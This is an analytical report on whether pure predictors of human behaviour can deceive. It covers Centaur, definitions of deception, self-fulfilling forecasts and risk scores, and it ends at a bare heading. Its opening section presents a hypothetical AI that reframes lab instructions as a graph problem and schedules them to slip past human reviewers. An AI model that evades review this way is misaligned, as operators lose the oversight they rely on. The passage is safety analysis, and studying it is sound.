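# Whether pure predictors of human belief and behavior can deceive through their outputs

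## Why a predictor without goals might escape the argument about deception

In AI safety research, deception means behavior by an AI system that gives people false beliefs, usually to the system's advantage. Researchers treat it as a central problem because most methods of keeping AI systems safe depend on people seeing what a system is doing and correcting it. The worry is mostly about systems that pursue goals, for instance by negotiating, running experiments, or writing and executing code. Many other systems only predict things, such as which patients will return to hospital, which candidate will win an election, which link a reader will click, or how a person would finish a sentence.

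A *pure predictor* is an idealized system whose outputs have no purpose except to be accurate predictions, and which has no preference about what happens as a result. It may hold detailed information about what people believe, and people may believe its outputs and act on them. But the best-known argument for expecting capable AI to deceive assumes that the AI has a goal, so it does not obviously apply to a pure predictor.

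### The argument from modelling plus a goal

The argument has five steps.

1. The system has an accurate model of its surroundings, including what people believe, what they check and how they react.
2. The system has a goal, in the thin sense that it searches for outputs that will bring about some result.
3. In some situations, a false belief in somebody's head would help to bring that result about.
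4. A capable system is good at finding whatever helps, including routes that nobody foresaw.
5. So a capable system will at some point find and produce deceptive outputs, unless something prevents it.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is a fact about the situation and stays true however engineers train the system. The system therefore need not contain a "deceptive" component that they could find and remove. Proponents illustrate this with a story they admit is fanciful. An AI system sends instructions to a biology laboratory, and its developers have trained it to drop any line of thought that resembles deception. Long instructions are delayed because human operators stop to review them. Training blocks any thought of evading review, but it does not block thinking about delays, which look like any other obstacle. The system rewrites the problem as an abstract graph in which the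 nodes are operators and the edge weights represent how carefully each one checks. A routine search of the graph returns a schedule that puts the long request on a certain weekday, after a dozen small ones. Each technique is useful and innocent elsewhere, but together they get the instructions past the reviewers.

Some critics reply that developers could give the system a second, equally strong goal of being open with its operators, so that it would also use its ingenuity to spot ways its own plans might mislead. Others suggest checking every plan, including plans for getting around the check. The usual answers are that penalties in training do not distinguish a system that avoids deceiving from one that avoids getting caught, and that a check can miss a problem that takes a form not seen in training. More moderate critics accept the argument for extremely capable systems but say that, for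 other systems, the risk depends on how capable the system is, how strongly its situation rewards deception, and how many ways it can influence events.

All of these replies assume that the system still has a goal. A pure predictor has none, which removes step 2. Step 3 then no longer applies, because a false belief cannot help to bring about a better result if no result counts as better than another. This holds even if steps 1 and 4 are entirely correct. Proponents of the argument accept that if deception would not serve any of the system's objectives, even an unrestricted search for useful deceptions would find none. They think this condition is extremely hard to meet for a system that has to accomplish ambitious things in the world. A predictor is a more promising candidate because it has nothing to accomplish beyond the prediction.

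A natural objection is that accuracy is also a goal. Whether this restores step 2 depends on what accuracy means in a given case. Working that out also requires distinguishing some properties that discussions of prediction often treat as one.

### Modelling people, training for accuracy, choosing outputs for their effects

Having a model of people, being trained for accuracy, and choosing outputs for their effects are three different properties. A model of people is information about them, which both a novelist and a confidence trickster have. A system is trained for accuracy if engineers adjusted it until its outputs matched the data, as with a rainfall model, which contains no model of people. A system chooses outputs for their effects if it compares what would follow from each possible output and gives the one with the preferred result. A chess program chooses moves this way without modeling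 anyone's beliefs.

The argument about deception requires a system that has a model of people and chooses its outputs by their effects. Training for accuracy on data about people supplies the model. Whether it also teaches the system to choose by effects depends largely on whether the effects of its outputs ever changed its score. If the data are a fixed record, those effects cannot change the score, because nothing a reader comes to believe will alter an event that has already happened. But if the system publishes forecasts and is then scored on events that those forecasts influenced, the effects can change its score, and a small version of step 2 returns.

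Another doubt, which is harder to resolve, is whether a particular network is a pure predictor. Training favors whatever performs well, and a network may perform well for reasons its designers did not intend, so good scores alone do not prove that it is a pure predictor.

### An existing example: Centaur

Centaur, a model of human choices, comes close to the specification. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B. They gathered 160 psychological experiments into a dataset, Psych-101, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They transcribed each session into plain English, so that one round of a gambling task became a sentence recording which button the participant pressed and how many points they received. Then they trained added parameters, equal in number to 0.15 percent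 of the base model's, to predict what the participants did. Only the participants' responses counted toward the training score, not the instructions or any other text.

That score doesn't depend on what anyone does with a prediction, because the participants had made their choices before the model existed. Training like this, in which no signal rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of releasing its predictions, is called consequence-invariant training.

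The team measured accuracy by negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. On participants held out of training, Centaur averaged 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialized cognitive models. This means Centaur typically gave the real choice a probability of about 64 percent, and the specialized models about 57 percent. Centaur did better than the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also kept its lead when a task had a new cover story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) or a third option to choose from. It seems to model people in particular, because in a set of economic games it predicted human responses with 64 percent accuracy but the responses of an artificial agent with matched statistics with only 35 percent accuracy.

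Most criticism of Centaur concerned the suggestion that the model is a step toward a unified theory of the mind, and one criticism also bears on whether it has goals. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, imagine a demon that can describe any task perfectly and compare it with any other. In one of the gambling tasks, a human participant tries to collect as much reward as possible from four options whose payoffs are unknown. The demon would say that Centaur, given the same task, takes in a string of text and returns the most probable continuation. That description fits every other experiment too, so all 12,720 possible pairs of experiments count as one task. On this view, Centaur is completing a story about someone in an experiment, not taking part in the experiment itself. Orr and colleagues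 use this as a reason to deny that Centaur is a general model of cognition, but it also matters for deception, because the participant's goal of collecting reward does not imply that the system predicting the participant has any goal.

Other critics question how far Centaur models people. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur fits human behavior best. They deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks. When only the sequence of choices remained, it still did so on two. Its scores fell in every altered condition, so the surrounding text does affect its predictions, but Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as how often people repeat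 or alternate their answers, and does not truly understand instructions. The J result can be read more favorably to Centaur, because the text still included the participant's earlier choices, and a system built to predict that participant should give more weight to those choices than to the order.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a whole run of choices unaided. In one of their tests, the first of two buttons gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and after fifty rounds the odds swap. People change buttons several rounds after the swap. When the researchers fed Centaur its own earlier choices, it shifted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. A rule that merely repeats the last choice also predicts an adaptive person well on most rounds but fails when left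 to itself. Binz and colleagues had run a similar test on another gambling task and reported that Centaur scored close to humans (54.12 against 52.78) and explored in a human-like way. Namazova and colleagues tried the same task and did not find the human pattern of exploring more when more rounds remain. The two results are hard to reconcile. Still, a system that keeps pressing a button after it has become the worse choice does not seem to be pursuing points.

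The broader complaint is that prediction explains nothing. In The New York Times (2025), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest called prediction in this context "a red herring", and Marcel Binz agreed that Centaur is not yet a theory of the mind. This report need not settle that dispute, because a forecast can mislead its readers whether or not it explains anything. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a larger successor dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses.

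### Three senses of deception

People say that liars, orchids that imitate insects, and faulty fuel gauges all deceive. Whether a predictor can deceive depends heavily on which sense of the word one has in mind.

*Intentional deception* is causing someone to hold a false belief on purpose. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a test for this that relies only on behavior. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and the signaller does not believe it. In this test, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. An agent intends an effect if it acts in order to bring the effect about, so it would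 have done something else if the effect had already been in place.

The main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and then chooses whether to attack. The signaller gains 2 if it is not attacked and 1 if its action suits its type, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. The target wants to attack only a weak opponent. In one stable outcome, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, whereas it would be attacked and get 1 if it retreated. If the target were never going to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The target acts as though the weak signaller is strong, which is false, and all the conditions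 for deception hold.

Ward and colleagues also describe two cases that leave somebody with a false belief but fail the test for deception. In one, a submarine crew honestly reports the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the other crew draws the wrong conclusion. The first crew did not intend that false belief. In the other, a tennis umpire who sees correctly 99 percent of the time calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire also believed the ball was in.

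*Functional deception* is output that regularly causes false beliefs and that a system produces because this effect serves its objective, whether or not it intends to deceive. The idea comes from the study of animal signals, and *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), bases its definition on it. The survey proposes that a signal is deceptive if the receiver's resulting action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, if that action is reasonable given what the receiver now believes, and if that belief doesn't match the signaller's own. These conditions alone would also cover accidents, such as a language model inventing an impressive reference and happening to be praised for it. The survey therefore adds three signs that the behavior has been selected for: the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments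 show that it changes beliefs and actions in the signaller's favor.

This definition depends on the word "because", which is open to dispute. A separate philosophical paper, *AI deception*, quotes a similar definition by Dung (2025), which requires that the behavior occur because the false beliefs further the entity's goals. The paper objects that such behavioral definitions arguably fail to distinguish deception from mere error. The survey's three marks are an attempt to make that distinction by experiment.

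*Misleading output* is the broadest category: any output that leads a reader to a false belief, whatever the reason the system produced it.

Suppose a bus stop display reads "3 minutes" when the bus is twelve minutes away, and a passenger who could have taken the tram across the road waits instead. Whether this is deception, and of what kind, depends on why the display is wrong. If the location sensor on the bus has failed, the display is only misleading. Now suppose the sensor works and the software correctly estimates twelve minutes, but the bus company lets the software try different ways of rounding and keep whichever loses the fewest passengers to the tram. The software ends up rounding optimistically because passengers believe the result. This is functional deception, even though nobody at the company decided to fool anyone and the software contains nothing resembling an intention.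 If a dispatcher who knows about the delay types in "3" to keep people from leaving, that is intentional deception, even if it happens only once. The dispatcher would have left the true time on the display if the passengers had been certain to stay anyway.

The passenger has the same false belief in each case, and looking at the display won't reveal which explanation is true. An investigator would have to find out whether the optimism is greater at stops near a tram line, whether it persists from week to week, and whether passengers leave when someone corrects it.

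### Predictions that change what they predict

Passengers hardly affect what the bus display reports on, but people can often hear a forecast about themselves and change what they do. A *performative prediction* changes the outcome it is about once somebody makes it known or acts on it. A *self-fulfilling prediction* is a performative prediction that helps to make itself true. According to Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the idea its modern form in 1948, and social scientists still use his definition. Kopec, who uses the term "reflexive", adds that a prediction counts even if announcing it only shifts the probability of the outcome, upward for a self-fulfilling prediction and downward for a self-frustrating one.

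A small example makes the structure plain. Twenty regulars come to a weekly dance whatever anyone says. Other people like a crowd, and for every two people in the announced forecast, one extra person turns up. If the organizer announces a forecast of *f*, attendance is

20 + *f*/2.

Suppose twenty people come to an event if the organizer announces no prediction, and one more comes for every two people predicted. If the organizer predicts 20, thirty come. If the organizer predicts 60, fifty come. Only a prediction of 40 is correct, since 20 + 40/2 = 40. A prediction that is still correct after people have reacted to it is a *fixed point*.

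If a hundred people come whenever the forecast is 50 or more, and only the twenty regulars come otherwise, then 20 and 100 are both fixed points. If people instead dislike crowds, so that a hundred come when the forecast is below 50 and twenty come otherwise, there is no fixed point and every announced number is wrong. The case with two fixed points is harder for a pure predictor. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, and whatever leads the predictor to choose one also determines whether the hall is full. Proper scoring rules are guaranteed to give honest reporting the best score only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome, so they do not solve this problem.

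Dancers who heard "40" announced were right if they believed that forty people would come, but wrong if they believed that forty would have come without the announcement. So a self-fulfilling prediction can be true and still leave people with a false belief about why the outcome happened or how good the forecaster is. Kopec illustrates the error about the forecaster with three voters, A, B and C. An analyst supposes that A will vote for candidate X and predicts on that basis that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, all three voters toss fair coins. X then wins with probability 3/4 if the supposition is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win for X favors the supposition by 3 to 1. If the analyst announces the prediction and B responds by voting for X instead of tossing a coin, X's overall chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 3/4. But a win is now weaker evidence for the supposition,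 favoring it by only 2 to 1, because X wins with probability 1 if the supposition is true and 1/2 if it is false.

For any actual predictor, investigators need to establish whether the output misleads, what exactly it misleads about, and whether anything selects for that effect. The selection can happen outside the predictor, through a training score that rises when people react in a certain way, repeated retraining on outcomes that earlier predictions shaped, or a company that keeps whichever version brings in more money. Chen and colleagues, comparing deception with ordinary fabrication by language models, point out that the answer has practical consequences. Errors call for better data and calibration. But if something rewards the false belief, correcting one output leaves the reward in place to produce the next, and investigators need adversarial tests and controlled interventions to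 find that reward.

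## Telling people what they are predicted to do: choice experiments and election forecasts

People may behave differently merely because they believe their behavior has been predicted, even if they don't know the prediction. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this on 1,305 people in four online studies. The main task was a real-money version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about prediction and choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to decision theory in 1969.

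Participants see two boxes and may take both or only Box B. Box A always holds $1. The instructions explain that an AI system has already predicted each participant's choice, and that Box B holds $3 if the system predicted the participant would take only Box B and nothing if it predicted both. Participants also learn that nothing they do now can change what is in the box, so taking both always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone. They don't learn what the system predicted or how often it is right.

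### How many people left the dollar behind

The first study had 200 participants. Half saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor, and half saw a picker wheel that filled Box B at random, with the same payoffs. Of the 100 people who saw the robot, 41 took only Box B, compared with 26 of the 100 who saw the wheel.

The second study, with 601 participants, varied how much contact people had with the system. Some only read that an AI had predicted their choice. Others first had an eight-exchange conversation with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, instructed to profile their attitude to risk and end by telling them it knew what they would do. The chat made no detectable difference. Without it, 45 percent of people took only Box B, and 42 percent did with it, compared with 15.3 percent in each of the matching random conditions. Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado found that the odds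 of giving up the sure dollar were 3.39 times as high when people believed an AI had made a prediction (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

They estimate the cost at between 10.7 and 42.9 percent of earnings, depending on what Box B held. About 42.9 percent of people in the AI conditions took only Box B, and each of them gave up $1. If Box B was always full, they each lost one of the four dollars available, which is a loss of 10.7 percent when averaged over everyone in those conditions. If it was always empty, they each lost the only dollar available, and the average loss was 42.9 percent.

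In the third study, 303 people read hypothetical stories with the same structure. In one, a job-seeker has interviewed at a company that makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere. The company has made its decision but not announced it when a second, equally attractive company offers an interview. Turning that interview down is like leaving Box A behind. The other stories involved a free mobile data coupon and a choice of freelance jobs. People gave up the sure benefit in 10.6 percent of cases when nobody had predicted their choice, in 26.7 percent when an AI had, and in 36.6 percent when a human expert had. The effect is therefore not limited to AI. Some participants' comments suggest they found a human expert a more acceptable judge.

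### Two ways of reasoning about the boxes

Someone who reasons causally notes that the contents of Box B are already settled and takes both boxes. Someone who reasons evidentially treats their own choice as a clue to what the predictor foresaw. If they take only Box B, a good predictor probably expected that, so the box is probably full. A person who thinks the predictor is right with probability *p*, and who reasons this way, expects

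3*p* dollars from Box B alone, and 1 + 3(1 − *p*) dollars from both boxes.

Under evidential reasoning, taking Box B alone has the higher expected payoff for someone confident enough in the predictor (*p* greater than 2/3), so Naito and Shirado do not call the choice irrational. Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain the choice, since people who scored higher on AI literacy were more likely to leave the dollar. People more willing to take risks were also more likely to leave it, while beliefs about free will made no difference.

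The evidence that participants reasoned evidentially is weaker. On average, those in the AI conditions of the second study thought the system would be right about 62 or 63 percent of the time, which is below 2/3. At 62.5 percent, the expected payoff is $1.88 for Box B alone and $2.13 for both boxes. Individual estimates varied, but the people who took only Box B did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than the people who took both. Naito and Shirado therefore add another factor, "internal coherence", which is the extent to which people expect to do what they foresee themselves doing. A statistical model that mixes causal and evidential reasoning fits the choices best, though only slightly better than one with evidential reasoning alone. The mixed model gives an 82.6 percent probability that coherence was higher with the AI than with the random generator, which Naito and Shirado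 accept is not decisive.

Some participants' explanations fit neither kind of reasoning. One person thought the AI would predict a careful choice and so did the opposite. If that guess had been right, Box B would have been empty and this person would have earned nothing.

No algorithm predicted anything in these experiments. In the first study, the program always entered "only Box B" as its prediction, so it was right about 41 people out of 100. Participants' false belief came from the experimenters' description, not from a predictor's output, so the experiments are poor evidence about whether predictors deceive. They are good evidence about the effect of the label "prediction" by itself. Many people will believe that a system knows their future choices without having seen it predict one correctly.

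### Five rounds with a prediction that never changed

In the fourth study, 201 people played the game five times and saw the prediction and the result after each round. For 100 of them, the program always predicted "only Box B", so Box B was always full. For the other 101, it always predicted "both boxes", so Box B was always empty. Nobody told the participants that the program would make the same prediction every round, whatever they chose.

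In the group where Box B was always full, the share of people taking it alone stayed roughly level. In the group where it was always empty, that share fell to 30.6 percent by the last round, and everyone who switched to taking both boxes made the program's prediction correct. Across the two groups, accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although the program had learned nothing. Participants' estimates of its accuracy stayed around 58 percent. An observer who saw only the accuracy figures might well conclude that the program was getting better at predicting people's choices.

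Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but people did not have to believe the prediction to fulfill it. They had repeatedly found Box B empty, and taking both boxes was the only way to earn anything. The researchers put more weight on the 30.6 percent who still took only Box B in the fifth round, twice the share in the random conditions of the second study. That comparison is loose because the five-round study had no random group, and participants in the second study made only a single choice.

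In the last round, the program that always predicted "both boxes" was right about 69 percent of the time, and people facing it earned about $0.69 each. The program that always predicted "only Box B" was right about 49 percent of the time, and people facing it earned about $3.51 each. Nobody in the experiment chose between the programs, but a company that kept whichever one had the better record would keep the one that left people poorer, even if nobody wanted that result.

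### Election forecasts: a correct number and a false impression

Election forecasters make real predictions, but readers can still draw a false conclusion from a sound one. A forecaster can present the same estimate as an expected share of the vote or as a chance of winning. The chance of winning is the probability that the vote share will be above one half, so it depends on the uncertainty of the estimate as well as the size of the lead. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) gives the example of a candidate at 52 percent with a standard error of 2 points. The candidate is one standard error above a tie and so has an 84 percent chance of winning, but newspapers used to report such a race as a statistical dead heat.

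Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested how readers interpret the two formats. They showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared the participant's views. Each participant randomly saw that candidate's expected vote share (between 45 and 55 percent), the equivalent chance of winning (between 13 and 87 percent), or both. Participants then gave their own estimates of the candidate's vote share and chance of winning.

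| What participants saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55 percent of the vote | 56.5 percent | 59.6 percent |
| 87 percent chance of winning | 64.6 percent | 69.9 percent |

People who saw the 87 percent figure thus expected a landslide in a fairly close race. Some of them had confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Of those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6 percent gave a vote share within one point of it. Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points. Taken literally, that margin makes a candidate at 55 percent almost certain to win, but it had no effect on their answers.

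The forecaster Nate Silver objected that the experiment found people to be underconfident when they see probabilities, the opposite of what its argument required. Gelman could not see what he meant, but the last column of the table supports Silver, since people who read "87 percent" put the chance at about 70 percent. Silver was talking about the chance of winning, which readers of a win probability underestimate, and the other side was talking about the margin, which they overestimate.

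Oleg Urminsky, a marketing researcher who ran similar experiments with Luxi Shen, raised another objection, that vote shares also mislead. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* describes their test with real forecasts of the 2016 presidential election. People who read that Hillary Clinton had on average a 74 percent chance of winning expected her to get 60 percent of the vote, when the forecast was 53 percent. People who read the 53 percent figure put her chance of winning at 60 percent. So a typical reader who is given only one of the two figures misjudges the other.

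Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) later tested a real forecast in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, surveying 2,934 people just before the first round of the 2022 French presidential election. Respondents saw *The Economist*'s forecast as vote shares, as each candidate's chance of reaching the second round, as a verbal description of that chance, as some combination of these, or not at all. People who saw only the vote shares lowered their estimate of Emmanuel Macron's share by almost 5 points, which brought it closer to the truth. People who saw only the probabilities raised it by about as much, which made them less accurate than people who saw no forecast. However, both formats, especially in combination, made people better at naming the two candidates who would advance. The same correct probability therefore left readers better informed about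 who would advance but worse informed about the candidates' vote shares.

### Whether the false impression keeps voters at home

If readers think a race is decided, some may not vote. Westwood and colleagues tested this with a game that 1,171 people played for five rounds. In each round, players belonged to one of two teams, saw a projected vote share and a chance of winning for their team, and decided whether to pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 percentage points when it was 40 points away. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

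This result does not depend on the misreading. It held after the researchers removed players who misremembered the numbers, and players who did well on a test of probability reacted the same way as those who did badly. Someone who correctly understands that one side is very likely to win may also stay at home. In the game, not voting was usually the profitable decision, because a $1 vote was worth buying only if it had more than a 25 percent chance of deciding the result. The forecasts were random numbers, as in the box experiments.

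Evidence from outside the game is mixed. Urminsky and Shen found no significant effect of forecasts on voting intentions in four studies with 854 people. Westwood and colleagues replied that intentions are a poor measure, because 93 percent of the people in their own survey said they would vote regardless of what they had read. Urminsky also pointed out that people misread forecasts least in close races, where a few abstentions could change the result, and most in lopsided races, where it would take many. Gelman thought little could be learned from a null result in such noisy data, and he was undecided about whether forecasts could swing an election.

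For *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a website that forecast the 2022 US races for governor and followed 1,327 people in 15 states. The forecasts changed people's emotions and their trust in forecasting, but only slightly affected whether they intended to take part in elections. In written comments, people disagreed about whether seeing their candidate ahead would encourage or discourage voting. In about a tenth of the responses collected before the results were known, people attributed an immoral purpose to the site, such as winning votes for one party, although the team had tried only to forecast accurately.

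Studies of actual votes mostly concern early results, which are more informative than forecasts. Westwood and colleagues cite a 12-percentage-point drop in turnout in French overseas territories that voted after the release of exit polls. In Peru's 2026 general election, logistical failures delayed voting at thirteen locations, so about 55,000 registered voters could cast their ballots after election-night estimates had come out. In *Information and voting*, Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra (2026) compared these places with similar ones that had voted on time and found patterns consistent with voters considering which candidates still had a chance.

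None of this work examines why news outlets favor win probabilities. Gelman suspects that forecasters benefit from numbers that jump around, because each jump is news. An outlet that kept the format because readers found the exaggerated lead exciting would be practicing functional deception, even though its numbers were correct. The output would be misleading but not functionally deceptive if the outlet kept the format because statisticians consider it the most complete summary.

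### When agents decide whether to trust the forecast

In the comments on Gelman's post, one reader suggested that forecasters account for the effect of publishing the forecast. Another replied that several forecasts might then be valid. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a simulated population whose members depend on one another, as people do in an epidemic.

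Suppose ten agents have 1 unit each, and each can pay 0.2 toward a shared defense. If at least five pay, everyone is safe. If fewer pay, each agent faces a 40 percent risk of losing its unit. An agent does better by keeping its money unless exactly four others pay. In that case, its payment completes the defense and leaves it with 0.8 instead of an expected 0.6.

Now suppose a forecaster publishes a prediction for each agent and everyone trusts it. If the forecaster predicts that nobody will pay, nobody does, since a single payment would achieve nothing. If the forecaster predicts that five particular agents will pay, each of those five expects the other four to pay and so pays too, while the remaining five keep their money. Both forecasts are fixed points and perfectly accurate, but the agents end up with 6 units in total under the first and 9 under the second.

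A forecaster that is repeatedly retrained for accuracy will usually end up at the worse of these. In this model, retraining means using what the agents just did as the next forecast. If the initial forecast is that three or seven will pay, no agent's payment is decisive, so nobody pays, and the next forecast is zero. If it is four, the six agents not expected to pay each see a chance to complete the defense, so all six pay. The next forecast is six, and then nobody pays. Only an initial forecast of exactly five avoids ending at zero. Góis and colleagues proved that when all agents belong to one group and fully trust the forecast, this process settles within two steps, and that the probability of its settling where nobody pays approaches 1 as the group grows. That outcome results from how the agents respond, not from anything in the training that favors it, and the forecaster's score does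 not show that anything is wrong.

In the full model, each agent weighs the forecast against its own expectation of what its neighbors will do. After each round, it shifts its trust toward whichever predicted their behavior better. Suppose an agent trusted the two equally, the forecast gave a neighbor a 0.1 probability of paying, and the agent's own estimate was 0.8. The neighbor did not pay. The forecast had given that result a probability of 0.9 and the agent had given it 0.2, so the agent's trust in the forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82.

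Góis and colleagues trained neural networks to make forecasts for 20 such agents in a network where a few agents had many neighbors. Forecasters trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless the share of agents who had to pay was as low as 20 or 30 percent. Forecasters trained for welfare got more groups over the threshold but were less accurate. To train for welfare, the researchers had to give the forecaster the agents' exact decision rule, which nobody has for real people. The agents also calculate their best response every time, whereas the participants in the two-box experiments clearly did not.

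Góis and colleagues conclude that pursuing accuracy alone is not a neutral choice, although they also write that knowingly publishing a wrong prediction is not ethically acceptable. In their smallest example, three agents stand in a line. Each end agent's group contains only itself and the middle agent, and is safe only if both pay. The middle agent's group contains all three and is safe if any two pay. Everyone is safe only if all three pay, but the middle agent will not pay if it correctly expects both neighbors to do so. A forecaster trained for welfare therefore has to make the middle agent believe that one neighbor will probably not pay. This is functional deception, though it benefits the agents as a group. Each false forecast lowers the middle agent's trust, so the forecaster must periodically restore it. A forecaster trained for accuracy instead predicts that nobody will pay. It is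 right every time, and the agents' trust in it approaches 100 percent.

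## Risk scores that come true because people act on them

A prediction can be self-fulfilling even if the person it is about never sees it. Staff at banks, hospitals and police departments read risk scores, and how they respond can bring about the predicted outcome. Suppose a lender charges 8 percent interest on a five-year loan of $10,000 if the applicant has a good score and 20 percent if the score is bad. The monthly payments are about $203 and $265. An applicant who can spare $230 a month would repay the loan at 8 percent but default at 20 percent, so the lender makes a bad score come true by acting on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses this mechanism as a standard example. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom King and Mertens quote in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, add that a bad score can also make insurance and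 work harder to get, "creating the financial distress they claim merely to indicate".

### A score that looks more accurate after it does harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. The hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers use the hospital's past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so they get low scores and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from patients who would benefit and gives it to patients who do not.

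This hospital is hypothetical, but doctors do use scores this way. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant partly to help doctors avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects.

Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumors and 100 have slow-growing ones. When all of them get radiotherapy, 30 of the first group and 70 of the second survive, and the model correctly gives the groups scores of 30 and 70 percent. After the hospital stops treating the low-scoring group, only 10 of them survive. In the other group, 70 still survive, so 20 more people die overall.

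The hospital checks the model by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a score separates people who have an outcome from people who do not. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The example has few enough patients to count every pair.

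| Pairs of one survivor and one patient who died | Everyone treated | Low-scoring group untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivor had the higher score | 70 × 70 = 4,900 | 70 × 90 = 6,300 |
| Both had the same score | 30 × 70 + 70 × 30 = 4,200 | 10 × 90 + 70 × 30 = 3,000 |
| Survivor had the lower score | 30 × 30 = 900 | 10 × 30 = 300 |
| All pairs | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 80 × 120 = 9,600 |
| AUC | (4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000 = 0.70 | (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 ≈ 0.81 |

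The model seems to have improved, although nobody has changed it. Suppose the hospital had instead stopped treating the slow-growing tumors, which radiotherapy does not affect. It would have spared 100 people the side effects without causing any deaths, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.70. An evaluator who compared the two policies by AUC would prefer the first, even though it caused 20 deaths.

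### Reading a change in accuracy

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this result holds generally under three assumptions: the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never reduces survival in either group, and doctors reserve it for patients with good predicted survival, the AUC cannot fall. This is true even if the treatment was helping the patients who lose it, so that more of them die. It is also true whatever the initial AUC, so good results on past records offer no protection. In simulations, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects.

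A score can also become less accurate because acting on it helps patients. Suppose that, with nobody treated, 30 patients survive in the low-scoring group and 70 in the high-scoring group. Doctors then use the score to give the low-scoring group a new treatment, and survival in that group rises to 50. Twenty fewer people die, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might drop a model that was saving lives.

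A rise in AUC means the gap between the groups has widened. Only one group's treatment has changed, so an investigator who knows which group that was can work out whether the change did harm.

| Who gets treatment under the score | Who got it before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good prospects | No one | Benefit | Harm |
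| Patients with poor prospects | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with poor prospects | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The other common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model calibrated on past records stays calibrated in use only if, for each group of patients, either treatment did not change or the change did not affect survival. So if a score stays calibrated, using it has not improved survival in any group.

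In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would find 10 percent survival where the model predicted 30. Researchers could easily misread this warning as a sign that the model was too optimistic. If they refitted the model to the new data, the 30 percent prediction would drop to 10 percent and the next check would find nothing wrong, which makes 10 percent a fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare such points to echo chambers because the data a model helps to produce do not contradict it.

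A score can also keep patients from benefiting when a treatment improves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical score used to exclude stem-cell transplant patients from ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, because their predicted survival is below 10 percent. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital would have no new cases from which to learn this.

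### The belief that becomes false

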